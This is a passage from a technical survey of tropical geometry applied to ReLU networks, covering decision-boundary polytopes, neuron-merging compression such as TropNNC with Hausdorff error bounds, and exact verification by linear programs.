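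Joyce and Verschelde start from the tropical recurrence, but their enumeration algorithm ends up with the same inequalities as any method based on activation patterns. They fix a state for every neuron and carry the slopes and constants of F, G and H through the layers. The inequalities for a neuron compare H with G, and in their proof H − G simplifies to the neuron's ordinary weighted input, with the same weights and bias as in the original network. Each state vector gives one activation region, which may be empty, and the method searches a tree of states instead of trying all 2ᴺ combinations for N neurons.

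Adding the corresponding terms to the recurrence extends the method to skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. The method also stores the affine function of each region, so later predictions for inputs in the same region need only one matrix product.

Lezeau and colleagues report running times for their own library but do not compare it with these other methods, so there is no evidence that the tropical form makes enumeration faster. They tested networks with at most 60 hidden neurons, and they recommend exact enumeration for theoretical study rather than for arbitrary modern architectures. They suggest that reusing work across the many similar linear programs could make larger networks feasible, which would equally help methods that walk between neighbouring regions.

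## Describing the decision boundary of a classifier by a polytope

A network v and a threshold c define a two-class classifier. An input is in the positive class if v exceeds c and in the negative class if v is below c, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where v = c. A complete list of linear regions is enough to find the boundary, because v is affine on each region and the solutions of v = c there form a flat piece or the empty set. The tropical form v = f − g gives another way to find it, as the set of inputs where the graphs of the convex functions f and g + c meet.

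### A hypersurface that contains the boundary

Zhang and colleagues proved that the decision boundary lies inside the tropical hypersurface of max(f, g + c). At a boundary point, f equals g + c, so a monomial of f and a monomial of g + c both attain the maximum of the combined polynomial. The point therefore lies on the hypersurface.

The argument works only if the two monomials are different functions. Zhang and colleagues state in their supplement that no monomial of f may differ from a monomial of g by exactly c. The running example violates this condition at two thresholds, c = 0 and c = 1, because f contains 0 and x + y while g contains 0 and x + y − 1. At c = 1 the set v = c includes the whole region where x and y are positive and x + y > 1, so the boundary has an area and most of it lies off the hypersurface.

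At c = 1/2 the condition holds. The combined polynomial is max(0, x, y, x + y, 1/2, x + y − 1/2), and two of its monomials are redundant, since 0 is always below 1/2 and x + y − 1/2 is always below x + y. That leaves max(1/2, x, y, x + y), whose hypersurface has five pieces:

| Piece | Monomials that tie | Classes on the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1/2 with x < 0 | 1/2 from g, y from f | negative, positive |
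| x + y = 1/2 with x, y > 0 | 1/2 from g, x + y from f | negative, positive |
| x = 1/2 with y < 0 | 1/2 from g, x from f | negative, positive |
| y = 0 with x > 1/2 | x and x + y, both from f | positive, positive |
| x = 0 with y > 1/2 | y and x + y, both from f | positive, positive |

The first three pieces make up the decision boundary. The last two are rays along which f bends but is larger than g + c, so the class does not change there. The containment is strict whenever f bends somewhere in the positive area or g bends somewhere in the negative area, which is the usual case.

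The same paper bounds how many separate areas each class can have. On each linear region of f, f − g is an affine function minus a convex one, so it is concave, and the inputs where a concave function exceeds c form a convex set. Each region of f therefore contains at most one positive piece, so there are at most as many connected positive areas as f has regions. By the same reasoning, there are at most as many connected negative areas as g has regions. In the running example, the bounds are four positive areas and two negative ones, but there is only one of each.

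### Which edges belong to the boundary

The lifted points of max(1/2, x, y, x + y) are (0, 0, 1/2), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Seen from above, the upper side of their convex hull is a unit square that the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) cuts into two triangles. The divided square has five edges, one for each piece of the hypersurface, and each piece is perpendicular to its edge. For example, the diagonal corresponds to the segment x + y = 1/2.

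The boundary can be found by marking each corner with the polynomial it came from. The corner (0, 0) comes from g + c and the other three from f. Three edges join corners with different marks, and they correspond to the three boundary pieces. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024) proved in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* that, in general, the boundary is the part of the hypersurface that corresponds to sign-mixed edges, those with one end from each polynomial. They regard the result as implicit in earlier work on versions of tropical geometry that keep track of signs. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) had already proved the same statement in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, with a second version for the case where a point of one polynomial lies on the upper side of the other's polytope.

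Without the marks, the polytope does not determine the classifier. The function max(1/2, x) − max(y, x + y) has the same combined polynomial as the running example, so it has the same polytope and hypersurface. But its decision boundary at threshold zero follows y = 1/2 for negative x, descends along x + y = 1/2, and then runs to the right along y = 0, a ray that is not part of the running example's decision boundary.

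### One hidden layer gives two zonotopes

For networks with one hidden layer, one can write the polytope directly in terms of the weights. *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) considers a network without biases that has one score for each of two classes. Each score is a weighted sum of hidden neurons max(a·x, 0), and the boundary is where the two scores are equal. Moving every term with a negative output weight to the other side of this equation leaves a tropical polynomial on each side.

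Let a neuron have input weights a and output weights b₁ and b₂ for the two classes. Write b⁺ for max(b, 0) and b⁻ for max(−b, 0). The neuron has coefficient b₁⁺ + b₂⁻ on the first side and b₂⁺ + b₁⁻ on the second. Each side is a sum of ReLU neurons with nonnegative coefficients, so its polytope is a zonotope. The neuron contributes a segment from the origin to (b₁⁺ + b₂⁻)a to the first zonotope and one from the origin to (b₂⁺ + b₁⁻)a to the second. The polytope of the maximum of the two sides is the convex hull of both zonotopes. Alfarra and colleagues assume integer weights and shift both zonotopes by the same vector, which does not affect the shape.

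Suppose a classifier has four neurons, max(x, 0), max(−x, 0), max(y, 0) and max(−y, 0). The first class's score is the sum of the first two, |x|, and the second class's score is the sum of the last two, |y|. The first class's zonotope is the horizontal segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the second's is the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The convex hull of the two segments is a diamond. Each of its four edges joins an endpoint of one segment to an endpoint of the other, so each corresponds to a piece of the decision boundary. For example, the normal to the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) points along (1, 1), the direction of the ray x = y > 0. Together, the four normals give the two lines where |x| = |y|.

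In general, some edges of the hull have both ends in the same zonotope. Such an edge is also an edge of that zonotope, so it is parallel to the weight vector of some neuron, and its normal directions lie in the hyperplane where that neuron switches. With one hidden layer, the extra pieces of the hypersurface are therefore places where a hidden neuron turns on or off but the class stays the same.

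If a network has biases, the flat polygon may not fully describe its boundary. A network without biases scales with its input, so if x is on the boundary, 2x is too, and with two inputs the boundary normally consists of rays from the origin. A network with biases can also have bounded boundary pieces. These correspond to edges in the interior of the flat polygon, which we can find only from the heights of the lifted points. In the running example, the two zonotopes are the flat unit square and the segment from (0, 0, 1/2) to (1, 1, −1/2). If we drop the heights, the hull is the unit square, whose edges are all horizontal or vertical, so none of them corresponds to the slanted segment of the boundary. Alfarra and colleagues state their main theorem without biases and leave the general case to an appendix.

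### The lottery-ticket pictures

Alfarra and colleagues used the polygon to study the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin. According to this hypothesis, a large randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that reaches similar accuracy in a similar number of training steps, if it starts from the same initial weights it had inside the large network. They trained a network with 2 inputs, 40 hidden units and 2 outputs, removed a percentage of the smallest weights, and retrained the rest from each of four initializations: the original one, the standard Xavier scheme, a standard Gaussian, and a Gaussian with variance 0.1. Then they drew the hull of the two zonotopes at increasing levels of pruning.

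With the original initialization, the polygon kept its orientation as pruning increased, but with the other three it rotated much more. Alfarra and colleagues take this as a sign that the lottery-ticket initialization preserves the decision boundary, and they give no theoretical reason for it.

The pictures support only a modest conclusion, because they show one architecture on one two-dimensional dataset and come with no numerical measure of how much the polygons differ. The original polygon has many corners, but most are so close together that only about four edges are visible. The orientation of an edge gives the direction of a boundary piece but not its position, so the boundary could shift sideways without turning the polygon. A simpler explanation for the result is that a network retrained from its original starting point may well end up with similar weights. Because the zonotopes are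 direct functions of the weights, the polygons would then be similar whether or not they are useful summaries of the boundary.

In an appendix, they ask whether the separate polytopes of the two scores would have served as well. According to the text, those polytopes changed a great deal under lottery-ticket pruning while the boundary barely moved. The caption of the accompanying figure says the opposite, so the comparison does little to answer the question.

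They also reformulate adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. One can hold the input fixed and change the first layer's weights until the boundary moves past it, instead of moving the input across the boundary. The two approaches are equivalent when both changes have the same effect on what the first layer computes. The optimization penalizes the weight change according to how much it disturbs the zonotopes. The method produced misclassified MNIST digits, though they say it is "not meant to be compared with (or beat)" the best attacks.

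### The space of all classifiers

The lottery-ticket experiment concerns where training ends up from different starting points. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar study the parameter space that training searches. Each of their classifiers is the sign of a difference f − g, where f has at most n monomials and g at most m. With d inputs, a classifier has (n + m)(d + 1) parameters, which is 18 for a pair the size of the running example's. They divide this parameter space in two ways.

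The first division, which does not depend on any data, groups classifiers whose boundaries have the same combinatorial type, meaning that their flat pieces meet in the same pattern. For example, with one input, let f = max(a₁ + s₁x, a₂ + s₂x) and g = b + tx. The boundary, where f = g, consists of two points exactly when t lies strictly between s₁ and s₂ and the point (t, b) lies above the segment from (s₁, a₁) to (s₂, a₂). These conditions involve products of parameters, so the groups are solution sets of polynomial inequalities. For larger polytopes, such sets can be arbitrarily complicated.

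The second division, the classification fan, depends on a finite set of data points. At a fixed data point p, a monomial's value a + s·p is linear in its parameters a and s, so the parameters for which a particular monomial is largest at p are given by linear inequalities. Choosing a largest monomial for every data point therefore gives a cone of classifiers, and these cones fill the parameter space. With N monomials and M data points, there are at most Nᴹ cones of full dimension. All classifiers in the interior of one cone classify the data identically, so they have the same 0/1 loss, the number of misclassified data points.

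If f and g have one monomial each, the classifier is linear. When a hyperplane can separate the data perfectly, there is a path from any linear classifier to a perfect one that passes through neighbouring cones without the number of mistakes ever rising. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar show that this fails when f and g have two monomials each.

The first example has four points on a line, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with the outer two positive and the inner two negative. No single monomial of f can be the largest at both outer points, because it would then also exceed g at the inner points. A different monomial of f must therefore be the largest at each outer point, and there are two ways to assign them. The perfect classifiers fill eight cones in two disconnected groups. The groups differ only in how the monomials of f are labeled, so every function in one group also appears in the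 other.

The second, more serious example has nine points in general position in the plane. Some classifiers with two monomials in f and two in g label all nine correctly. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar used a computer to find 16 cones with no mistakes, in 8 disconnected groups, and 304 cones with one mistake, in 28 groups. One of the 28 groups has 20 cones, none of which shares a wall with a cone with no mistakes. Any path through shared walls from this group to a cone with no mistakes must pass through a cone with two or more. The 0/1 loss therefore has local minima that are not global.

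This does not show that training gets stuck in such places. The 0/1 loss is flat inside every cone, so gradient descent minimizes a smooth substitute. It also updates a network's weights, and networks of a given architecture occupy only part of this parameter space.

### Counting the pieces exactly

Piwek and colleagues give an algorithm that counts the sign-mixed edges. It represents each neuron's two polynomials as sets of lifted points and updates the sets through the layers with the recurrence from the first section. It then computes the upper side of the hull of all the points and counts the edges whose ends come from different polynomials. The total number of linear pieces is the number of vertices on the upper side of the polytope of f + g, one for each full-dimensional overlap of a region of f with a region of g. The running example has three sign-mixed edges and seven linear pieces.

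Like the monomial counts in the first section, both counts depend on the chosen pair (f, g). Piwek and colleagues note that their total treats two regions as separate if the network computes the same affine function on both through different activation patterns. Similarly, the boundary count can count one flat piece as several. Adding max(0, x − y) to both polynomials of the running example splits the segment x + y = 1/2 where it crosses the line x = y, which raises the count from three to four.

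They tested networks with two inputs and two hidden layers on synthetic data. On a grid of nine Gaussian clusters, networks with 10 neurons in each hidden layer had on average 43 boundary pieces out of 190 linear pieces after ordinary training. On two interleaved spirals, a harder task, they used 30 neurons in each hidden layer and compared three ways of training, with ten runs each:

| Training on the spirals | Boundary pieces | All linear pieces | Test accuracy | Robustness to noise |
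|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| With random noise on the inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 98.9% |

Piwek and colleagues conclude that simpler boundaries go with greater robustness and that the boundary count behaves largely independently of other measures. The spiral results support the first claim better than the second. Adversarial training reduced the boundary count by 31 percent and the total count by 35 percent, so the total would have led to the same conclusion. On the Gaussian clusters, the three methods had average boundary counts of 43, 41 and 36, with standard deviations between 3 and 5, and robustness scores between 96 and 98 percent. The training curves are better evidence for independence, since the boundary count usually peaked later than the total count and the size of the weights. Piwek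 and colleagues acknowledge that counting the pieces ignores their length and how they fit together.

### What the polytope adds to sampling

With two inputs, one can draw a decision boundary by classifying the points of a fine grid, as Alfarra and colleagues do beside their polygons. The marked polytope gives every piece of the boundary, including those too small for the grid or outside the plotted window. It also gives an exact equation for each piece, found by setting its two monomials equal. A grid cannot show that the ray x = 1/2 in the running example continues forever without another bend.

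These advantages come from knowing all the pieces of the boundary, which the region-by-region methods of the previous section also find. In the running example, solving v = 1/2 on each of the seven regions gives a boundary piece on three of them. No one has shown that using the polytope is a faster way to find the pieces.

At higher input dimensions, the polytope is harder to visualize and takes more computation. With 40 hidden neurons and 2 inputs, each zonotope has at most 80 vertices. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, the same 40 neurons can give each zonotope 2⁴⁰ vertices, about a trillion. The segments that generate the zonotopes are still easy to store, but they are only rescaled rows of the weight matrix. Sampling near actual images concentrates on the part of the boundary that matters for them, whereas the full polytope includes every piece, however far it is from any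 data. Finding the distance from one input to the boundary, covered in a later section, does not require listing every piece either.

The containment and the rule for sign-mixed edges hold at any depth, because they need only some pair (f, g). The description by two zonotopes does not extend beyond one hidden layer, because the polytopes of f and g are then built from hulls of zonotopes. Alfarra and colleagues extend their method to deep networks with what they call a greedy heuristic, applying it to each successive block of two affine layers with a ReLU between them. They use this for pruning. It does not describe the decision boundary of the whole network, because the hull for an inner block concerns only that block's own inputs and outputs.

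For a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and a ReLU on the output, the general construction of Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar allows up to 2²¹⁰ monomials in g and twice as many in f. Nearly all of these are redundant, and exact counting is feasible at this size, but Piwek and colleagues call the method impractical for large models, especially as input dimension and depth grow. Computing the Minkowski sums takes most of the time, and most of the points they produce don't affect the boundary.

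## Shrinking a network by approximating its zonotopes

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network so that it takes less memory and runs faster. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds one segment to the zonotope of f or of g. The segment is given by the neuron's input weights and bias, scaled by the absolute value of its output weight. Tropical geometry therefore turns removing neurons into the problem of finding two zonotopes with fewer segments that lie close to the original two.

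A smaller network would also help verification, because exact methods slow down quickly as the number of neurons grows. But a proof about the small network carries over to the original only if the two networks' outputs provably stay close on every input in question, which similar test accuracy does not guarantee.

### From polynomial division to a bound on the error

The first attempts used a tropical form of division. Dividing a polynomial p by d means finding a quotient q and a remainder r that bring max(q + d, r) as close as possible to p. In the running example, dividing f = max(0, x, y, x + y) by max(0, x) gives exactly max(0, y). Smyrnis and Maragos, in *Multiclass Neural Network Minimization via Tropical Newton Polytope Approximation*, used approximate division based on Newton polytopes to shrink classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They report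 much smaller networks with "adequate performance". Kordonis and Maragos (2025) point out that the analysis in this line of work covered only polynomials with integer coefficients, which trained networks do not have.

Alfarra and colleagues instead pruned weights so that the polytope of the decision boundary, the convex hull of two zonotopes, changed as little as possible. They removed 90 percent of the weights from the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 with a marginal drop in accuracy on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). These networks are far larger than such data require, so we can't tell from the 90 percent figure alone how much the polytope contributed. A merging method described below removes 64 percent of the parameters of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and loses 0.06 points of accuracy.

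*Neural Network Approximation Based on Hausdorff Distance of Tropical Zonotopes* (Misiakos, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far the outputs can move, and *TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2026) tightens that bound. The Hausdorff distance H(P, P̃) between two shapes P and P̃ is the largest distance from any point of either shape to the nearest point of the other. For polytopes, it is enough to check the corners of each one against the whole of the other.

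Let p and p̃ be tropical polynomials with lifted polytopes P and P̃. The theorem states that for every input x of length at most r,

|p(x) − p̃(x)| ≤ √(r² + 1) · H(P, P̃).

The proof starts from a corner (a, b) of P that attains the maximum at a given x, so p(x) = a·x + b. Let (u, c) be the point of P̃ nearest to this corner. Every point of P̃ gives a lower bound on p̃, so p̃(x) ≥ u·x + c. Therefore p(x) − p̃(x) is at most (a − u)·x + (b − c), which is the inner product of (a − u, b − c) and (x, 1). These vectors have lengths at most H(P, P̃) and √(r² + 1), so the difference is at most H(P, P̃)·√(r² + 1). Swapping p and p̃ gives the same bound on p̃(x) − p(x). For a network with several outputs, adding these bounds for the f and g of every output bounds the sum of the output errors.

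Misiakos and colleagues had measured distances only from corner to corner. The change affects which small zonotope looks best. An earlier version of the newer work, *TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2024), gives the example of replacing two segments of length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees, with a single segment. The corner-to-corner distance is 0.87 for their mean and 1 for their sum, so the mean looks better. The Hausdorff distance is still 0.87 for the mean but only 0.5 for the sum, because the corners that the sum misses lie close to its middle.

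### A bound that is exact for a bad replacement

Fotopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The neurons are max(x, 0) and a constant 1, which is a neuron with weight 0 and bias 1. The outputs are

v₁ = 3 max(x, 0) + 5 and v₂ = 4 max(x, 0) + 2.

The zonotopes of v₁ and v₂ are rectangles, the first with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 5) and the second with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2). To replace both neurons with one, the method takes the mean of their input vectors, (0.5, 0.5), and adds their weights for each output, 3 + 5 = 8 and 4 + 2 = 6. The smaller network computes 8 max(0.5x + 0.5, 0) and 6 max(0.5x + 0.5, 0).

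The new polytope for v₁ is the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 4). The corner of the rectangle farthest from it is (0, 5), at a distance of 5/√2 ≈ 3.54. For inputs with |x| ≤ 1, the theorem bounds the error by √2 times this distance, which is 5. The true error at x = −1 is also 5, because the original output there is 5 and the new one is 0. The bound is tight here, but the compression is poor, since v₁ only ranges from 5 to 8 on this interval.

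The bound for v₂ is loose, at 4 when the true worst error is 2. It comes from the farthest corner, (4, 0), which is at a distance of 2.83. The corner represents the monomial 4x, which is always below 4x + 2 and so never attains the maximum. The Hausdorff distance still counts this corner because it compares whole polytopes, not only their upper sides. In the earlier version of the paper, Fotopoulos and colleagues suggest using the upper sides as future work.

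A single neuron can do much better on v₁ alone. For |x| ≤ 1, max(1.5x + 5.75, 0) is never off by more than 0.75. Its segment is still 2.9 away from the rectangle, so the theorem only guarantees an error of at most 4.1. The zonotope closest in Hausdorff distance therefore need not give the network with the smallest error on a given range of inputs. The example is also artificial because the constant neuron acts as an output bias, which Fotopoulos and colleagues leave out for simplicity. With an output bias, one could delete that neuron without adding any error.

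### How TropNNC merges neurons

For a network with one output, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute each neuron's segment, and separate the segments with positive output weights from those with negative ones.
2. Cluster each group with K-means, which repeatedly assigns every vector to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors.
3. Replace each cluster with the sum of its segments.
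4. Build one neuron from each sum, with output weight 1 or −1.

In the running example, the positive segments are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their sum is (1, 1, 0). Merging them leaves two neurons:

ṽ = max(x + y, 0) − max(x + y − 1, 0).

The approximation ṽ equals v wherever x and y have the same sign, and elsewhere it is too small by the lesser of |x| and |y|. The Hausdorff distance between the unit square and its diagonal is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the theorem bounds the error on the disc of radius 1 by 1. The largest actual error there is 0.71. It occurs, for example, at (0.71, −0.71), where v = 0.71 and ṽ = 0, so the merger changes that point's class.

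Misiakos and colleagues used the mean of each cluster where TropNNC uses the sum. For two identical neurons, the sum reproduces their combined output exactly, while the mean gives only half of it. The older error bound therefore has a term that remains even when all the neurons in a cluster coincide. TropNNC's error is at most √(r² + 1) times the sum, over all neurons, of the smaller of δ and the length of the neuron's segment, where δ is the largest distance from any segment to its cluster centre. This bound shrinks to zero as the clusters become tight.

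One can also prove this bound without polytopes. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the segments in a cluster and ḡ their mean. The merged neuron computes the same function as n copies of a neuron with segment ḡ. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output of neuron i differs from that of its copy by at most √(r² + 1) times the distance from gᵢ to ḡ. The merged neuron's output also never exceeds the sum of the original outputs, so no neuron can add more to the error than its own largest output. Summing these limits over the neurons gives a slightly sharper version of the bound. For the running example it gives 1.41√(r² + 1), while the Hausdorff distance gives 0.71√(r² + 1). The polytopes give a tighter bound here, but only if one can compute the distance, which is impractical for wide layers with many inputs because the polytopes have too many corners. TropNNC never computes it.

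In a network with several outputs, a merged neuron has one set of input weights but can have a different output weight for each output. Fotopoulos and colleagues therefore cluster the neurons by a vector that includes the input weights, the bias and all the output weights. Each merged neuron starts with the mean of its cluster's input weights and the sum of its cluster's output weights. The algorithm then alternates between two updates. It holds the input weights fixed and chooses each output weight so that the new segment is as close as possible to the sum of the cluster's segments for that output. Then it holds the output weights fixed and chooses the input weights by least squares.

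In the two-neuron example, one round moves the input weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.48, 0.52) and the output weights from 8 and 6 to about 8.07 and 5.91. The worst error on v₁ falls only from 5 to 4.7. The iteration is a standard way to find the best rank-one approximation of a matrix, the closest matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector. Each row of the matrix here is the sum of the cluster's segments for one output.

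With several outputs, two neurons in the same cluster may push one output in opposite directions, a problem the single-output algorithm avoids. Their segments then belong to different zonotopes, but the merged neuron can contribute to only one of them. The bound for several outputs adds the full length of every segment in the other zonotope.

For a deep network, the algorithm treats each hidden layer in turn as the middle of a small network, with the previous layer as its input and the next as its output. In convolutional layers, which slide small filters called kernels over an image, it flattens the kernels into vectors and merges channels instead of neurons. A variant lets the amount of compression differ between layers by replacing K-means with hierarchical clustering, which joins nearby vectors until the remaining clusters are farther apart than a threshold.

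Instead of using k-means as a shortcut, one could minimize the Hausdorff distance directly. *On Finding the Closest Zonotope to a Polytope in Hausdorff Distance* (2024) gives a method that adjusts a zonotope step by step in directions that bring it closer to a given polytope. It lists ReLU pruning as a motivation and cites an earlier result that derives the same zonotope problem from convex optimization theory, so the geometric formulation of pruning does not depend on tropical algebra.

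### Results on image classifiers

Fotopoulos and colleagues repeated an experiment by Misiakos and colleagues on a small convolutional network. They compressed only its last hidden layer, which has 1,000 neurons, and did not retrain the network afterwards. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent over five repetitions.

| Neurons kept | MNIST, Misiakos and colleagues | MNIST, TropNNC | Fashion-MNIST, Misiakos and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, TropNNC |
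|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.54 | 98.54 | 89.16 | 89.16 |
| 50% | 97.85 | 98.49 | 88.17 | 89.00 |
| 25% | 96.69 | 98.36 | 86.33 | 88.70 |
| 10% | 96.25 | 97.96 | 84.91 | 88.24 |
| 5% | 95.17 | 97.06 | 81.48 | 87.42 |

The advantage of TropNNC grows as fewer neurons remain, and its results vary less between repetitions. The earlier version of the paper has a more extreme test, in which the network only has to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. With three of the 1,000 neurons left, the single-output method of Misiakos and colleagues scored 86.4 percent and TropNNC scored 99.5 percent, the same as the full network. Since three neurons were enough, the layer was mostly redundant, so this test is better for comparing the two merging rules than for measuring how hard compression is.

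Fotopoulos and colleagues also compared TropNNC with methods from outside tropical geometry, on larger networks. One of these, ThiNet, removes the neurons or channels that contribute least to the next layer's input, as measured on training images. They gave ThiNet 5,000 images, while TropNNC used only the weights. TropNNC matched or outperformed ThiNet on the fully connected layers of AlexNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two performed about equally on the convolutional layers of VGG, in a test that removed at most 30 percent of the channels. They ran each method that involves randomness five times and kept the best compressed model, a choice that requires some data.

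CUP is closer to TropNNC, since it also clusters similar channels and needs no data. It selects the channel with the largest weights in each cluster. The next table compares the two on VGG for CIFAR-10 and on ResNet18 for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Operations are given in billions of arithmetic steps per image.

| Network | Method | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Accuracy |
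|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Original | 14.7 | 0.63 | 93.64% |
| | CUP | 6.24 | 0.46 | 92.41% |
| | TropNNC | 5.22 | 0.46 | 93.58% |
| | CUP | 3.61 | 0.39 | 16.02% |
| | TropNNC | 2.75 | 0.39 | 91.71% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Original | 11.69 | 3.64 | 69.75% |
| | CUP | 11.66 | 3.58 | 66.80% |
| | TropNNC | 11.66 | 3.48 | 68.95% |
| | CUP | 11.17 | 3.15 | 28.45% |
| | TropNNC | 10.98 | 2.92 | 41.65% |

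The difference is large on VGG. At 0.39 billion operations, CUP's accuracy is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, while TropNNC has lost about two points. Much of this difference comes from the alternating updates. A VGG network with 2.75 million parameters scored 86.2 percent without them, while a slightly smaller one scored 91.2 percent after three rounds.

On ResNet18, TropNNC also beats CUP, but neither method's result is of much practical use. TropNNC loses 28 points of accuracy when it removes a fifth of the operations. The theory does not cover ResNet18's skip connections, and the method cannot compress the last convolutional layer of each block that a skip connection bypasses. Fotopoulos and colleagues hypothesize that the sum of the skipped signal and the layer's output is harder to approximate than the layer alone.

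### Comparison with current pruning practice

Fotopoulos and colleagues describe their method, TropNNC, as "not currently state-of-the-art". They note that data-driven methods tend to outperform those that use only the weights, because the inputs that reach a layer determine which neurons matter. Global methods such as NISP and SPvR, which rank neurons by their effect on the final layer, are also replacing methods that compress one layer at a time, as TropNNC and ThiNet do. ThiNet dates from 2017, so matching it does not show that TropNNC is competitive with current methods. No method in these tests retrained the network after pruning, which is a fair way to compare compression rules, but retraining is common in practice and can recover much of the lost accuracy.

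Fotopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for merging neurons also has a precedent in neuron merging, which Kim and colleagues used in 2020 to make up for neurons that another method had deleted. The geometry adds a reason to prefer the sum to the mean and shows that merging works when the clusters are tight. It also lets us view ordinary pruning as a clustering in which all the deleted neurons form one extra cluster that a zero neuron replaces. This cluster is rarely tight, and methods that score neurons one by one do not look for a better grouping.

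Approximating the polytopes can also produce replacements that are not ReLU neurons. Fotopoulos and colleagues take the sum max(αx + 1, 0) + max(1 − αx, 0), which no single ReLU neuron can reproduce and whose polytope is a rhombus. The ellipse that touches each side at its midpoint corresponds to the smooth function 1 + √((1 + α²x²)/2), which equals the original sum at its two bends and is smaller elsewhere. They expect this kind of approximation to work badly in high dimensions, where a ball inside a cube is far from the cube's corners.

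### Carrying a verified property over to the original network

Suppose a verifier proves that the small network's score for one class exceeds its score for another by at least m on a set of inputs. If the errors of all the outputs add up to at most E on that set, the original network's scores differ by at least m − E, so it also scores the first class higher if m is greater than E.

The running example shows how this can fail. The merged network ṽ never exceeds 1, but the original network has v = 7 − 1 = 6 at (7, −5). Limiting the inputs to the disc of radius 1 gives a valid but loose bound. The error bound there is 1, so ṽ ≤ 1 implies v ≤ 2, whereas the true maximum of v on the disc is 1.

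With one hidden layer, the method can work if many neurons are near duplicates, because then E is small. But the theorem covers a ball around the origin, and verification usually concerns a small neighbourhood of one image. An MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can have a length of up to 28. If the Hausdorff distances add up to 0.1, E can be as large as 2.8, however small the neighbourhood is. Moving the origin to the image makes the radius small, but it changes every neuron's bias and therefore the polytopes, so one would have to measure their distance again for each image.

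Depth makes the problem worse because each layer can amplify the error from earlier layers before adding its own. If each of three compressed layers adds an error of 0.1 and can amplify an incoming error by a factor of 5, the total can reach 0.1 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 = 3.1. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers, so even if each one only doubled the incoming error, an error in the first could be 4,096 times larger after the last.

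Fotopoulos and colleagues prove a guarantee for deep networks that multiplies each layer's error by a factor that depends on how signals and errors scale through the other layers. They need an additional theorem to show that merging does not make a layer's weights much larger, which can happen because merging adds up neurons' output weights, whereas deleting neurons never has this effect. The theorem assumes tight clusters and output weights that do not cancel too much, and they checked both conditions on a fully connected network and a VGG network. They use this worst-case guarantee to explain which layers matter most, not to transfer proofs from one network to another. Their experiments measure accuracy on test images, which can stay high even when the worst error over a ball of inputs is large.

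The bound can be small enough for a single layer with many near-duplicate neurons, but the arithmetic makes this unlikely for deep networks, and no experiment here shows a case where it works. A verifier could probably get a much smaller bound by directly bounding the difference between the original and compressed networks. However, it would have to process both networks at once, and together they have more neurons than the original, so the compression would save nothing.

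Merging only neurons with positive output weights, or only those with negative ones, avoids the error term. Replacing several ReLU neurons with the ReLU of their summed inputs never increases the total, because max(a + b, 0) ≤ max(a, 0) + max(b, 0). In a network with one hidden layer and one output, merging only neurons with positive output weights therefore gives a network whose output is never above the original's. Any lower bound proved for the small network also holds for the original. In the running example, ṽ is never negative, since max(x + y, 0) is at least max(x + y − 1, 0), and so v is never negative either. Merging only neurons with negative output weights transfers upper bounds in the same way. This does not extend directly to deep networks, where one neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The small network may also be too far below the original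 to satisfy the property, in which case the attempt is inconclusive.

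## Verifying a property exactly in the tropical form

The compression methods in the previous section are meant to reduce the computation needed for verification by changing the network. The tropical form v = f − g also gives a direct method for verifying the original network. Suppose we want to prove that v stays above a threshold c on a box of inputs. We can get an exact answer by solving several linear programs, each of which minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. One program is not enough because v can bend both upward and downward.

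### One linear program for each monomial of g

Let g be the maximum of the monomials m₁, …, m_k. Subtracting the largest of several numbers gives the smallest of the differences, so

f − g = min(f − m₁, …, f − m_k).

The minimum of v on the box is therefore the smallest of the k minima of f − mⱼ. Each f − mⱼ is convex, because f is convex and mⱼ is affine. To minimize it, we add a variable t, require t to be at least as large as every monomial of f, and minimize t − mⱼ(x) over the box, which is a linear program. The property holds exactly when all k minima are above c. If one is not, the minimizing x is a counterexample, because v never exceeds f − mⱼ.

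Only g has to be expanded into monomials. If f is a sum of ReLU neurons, one variable per neuron can replace t, each constrained to be at least 0 and at least the neuron's input. The same substitution works layer by layer in a deep network, because the formula for f uses only maxima and nonnegative multiples. In this respect f resembles an input-convex network, a ReLU network whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative. Minimizing such a network takes polynomial time, as Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*.

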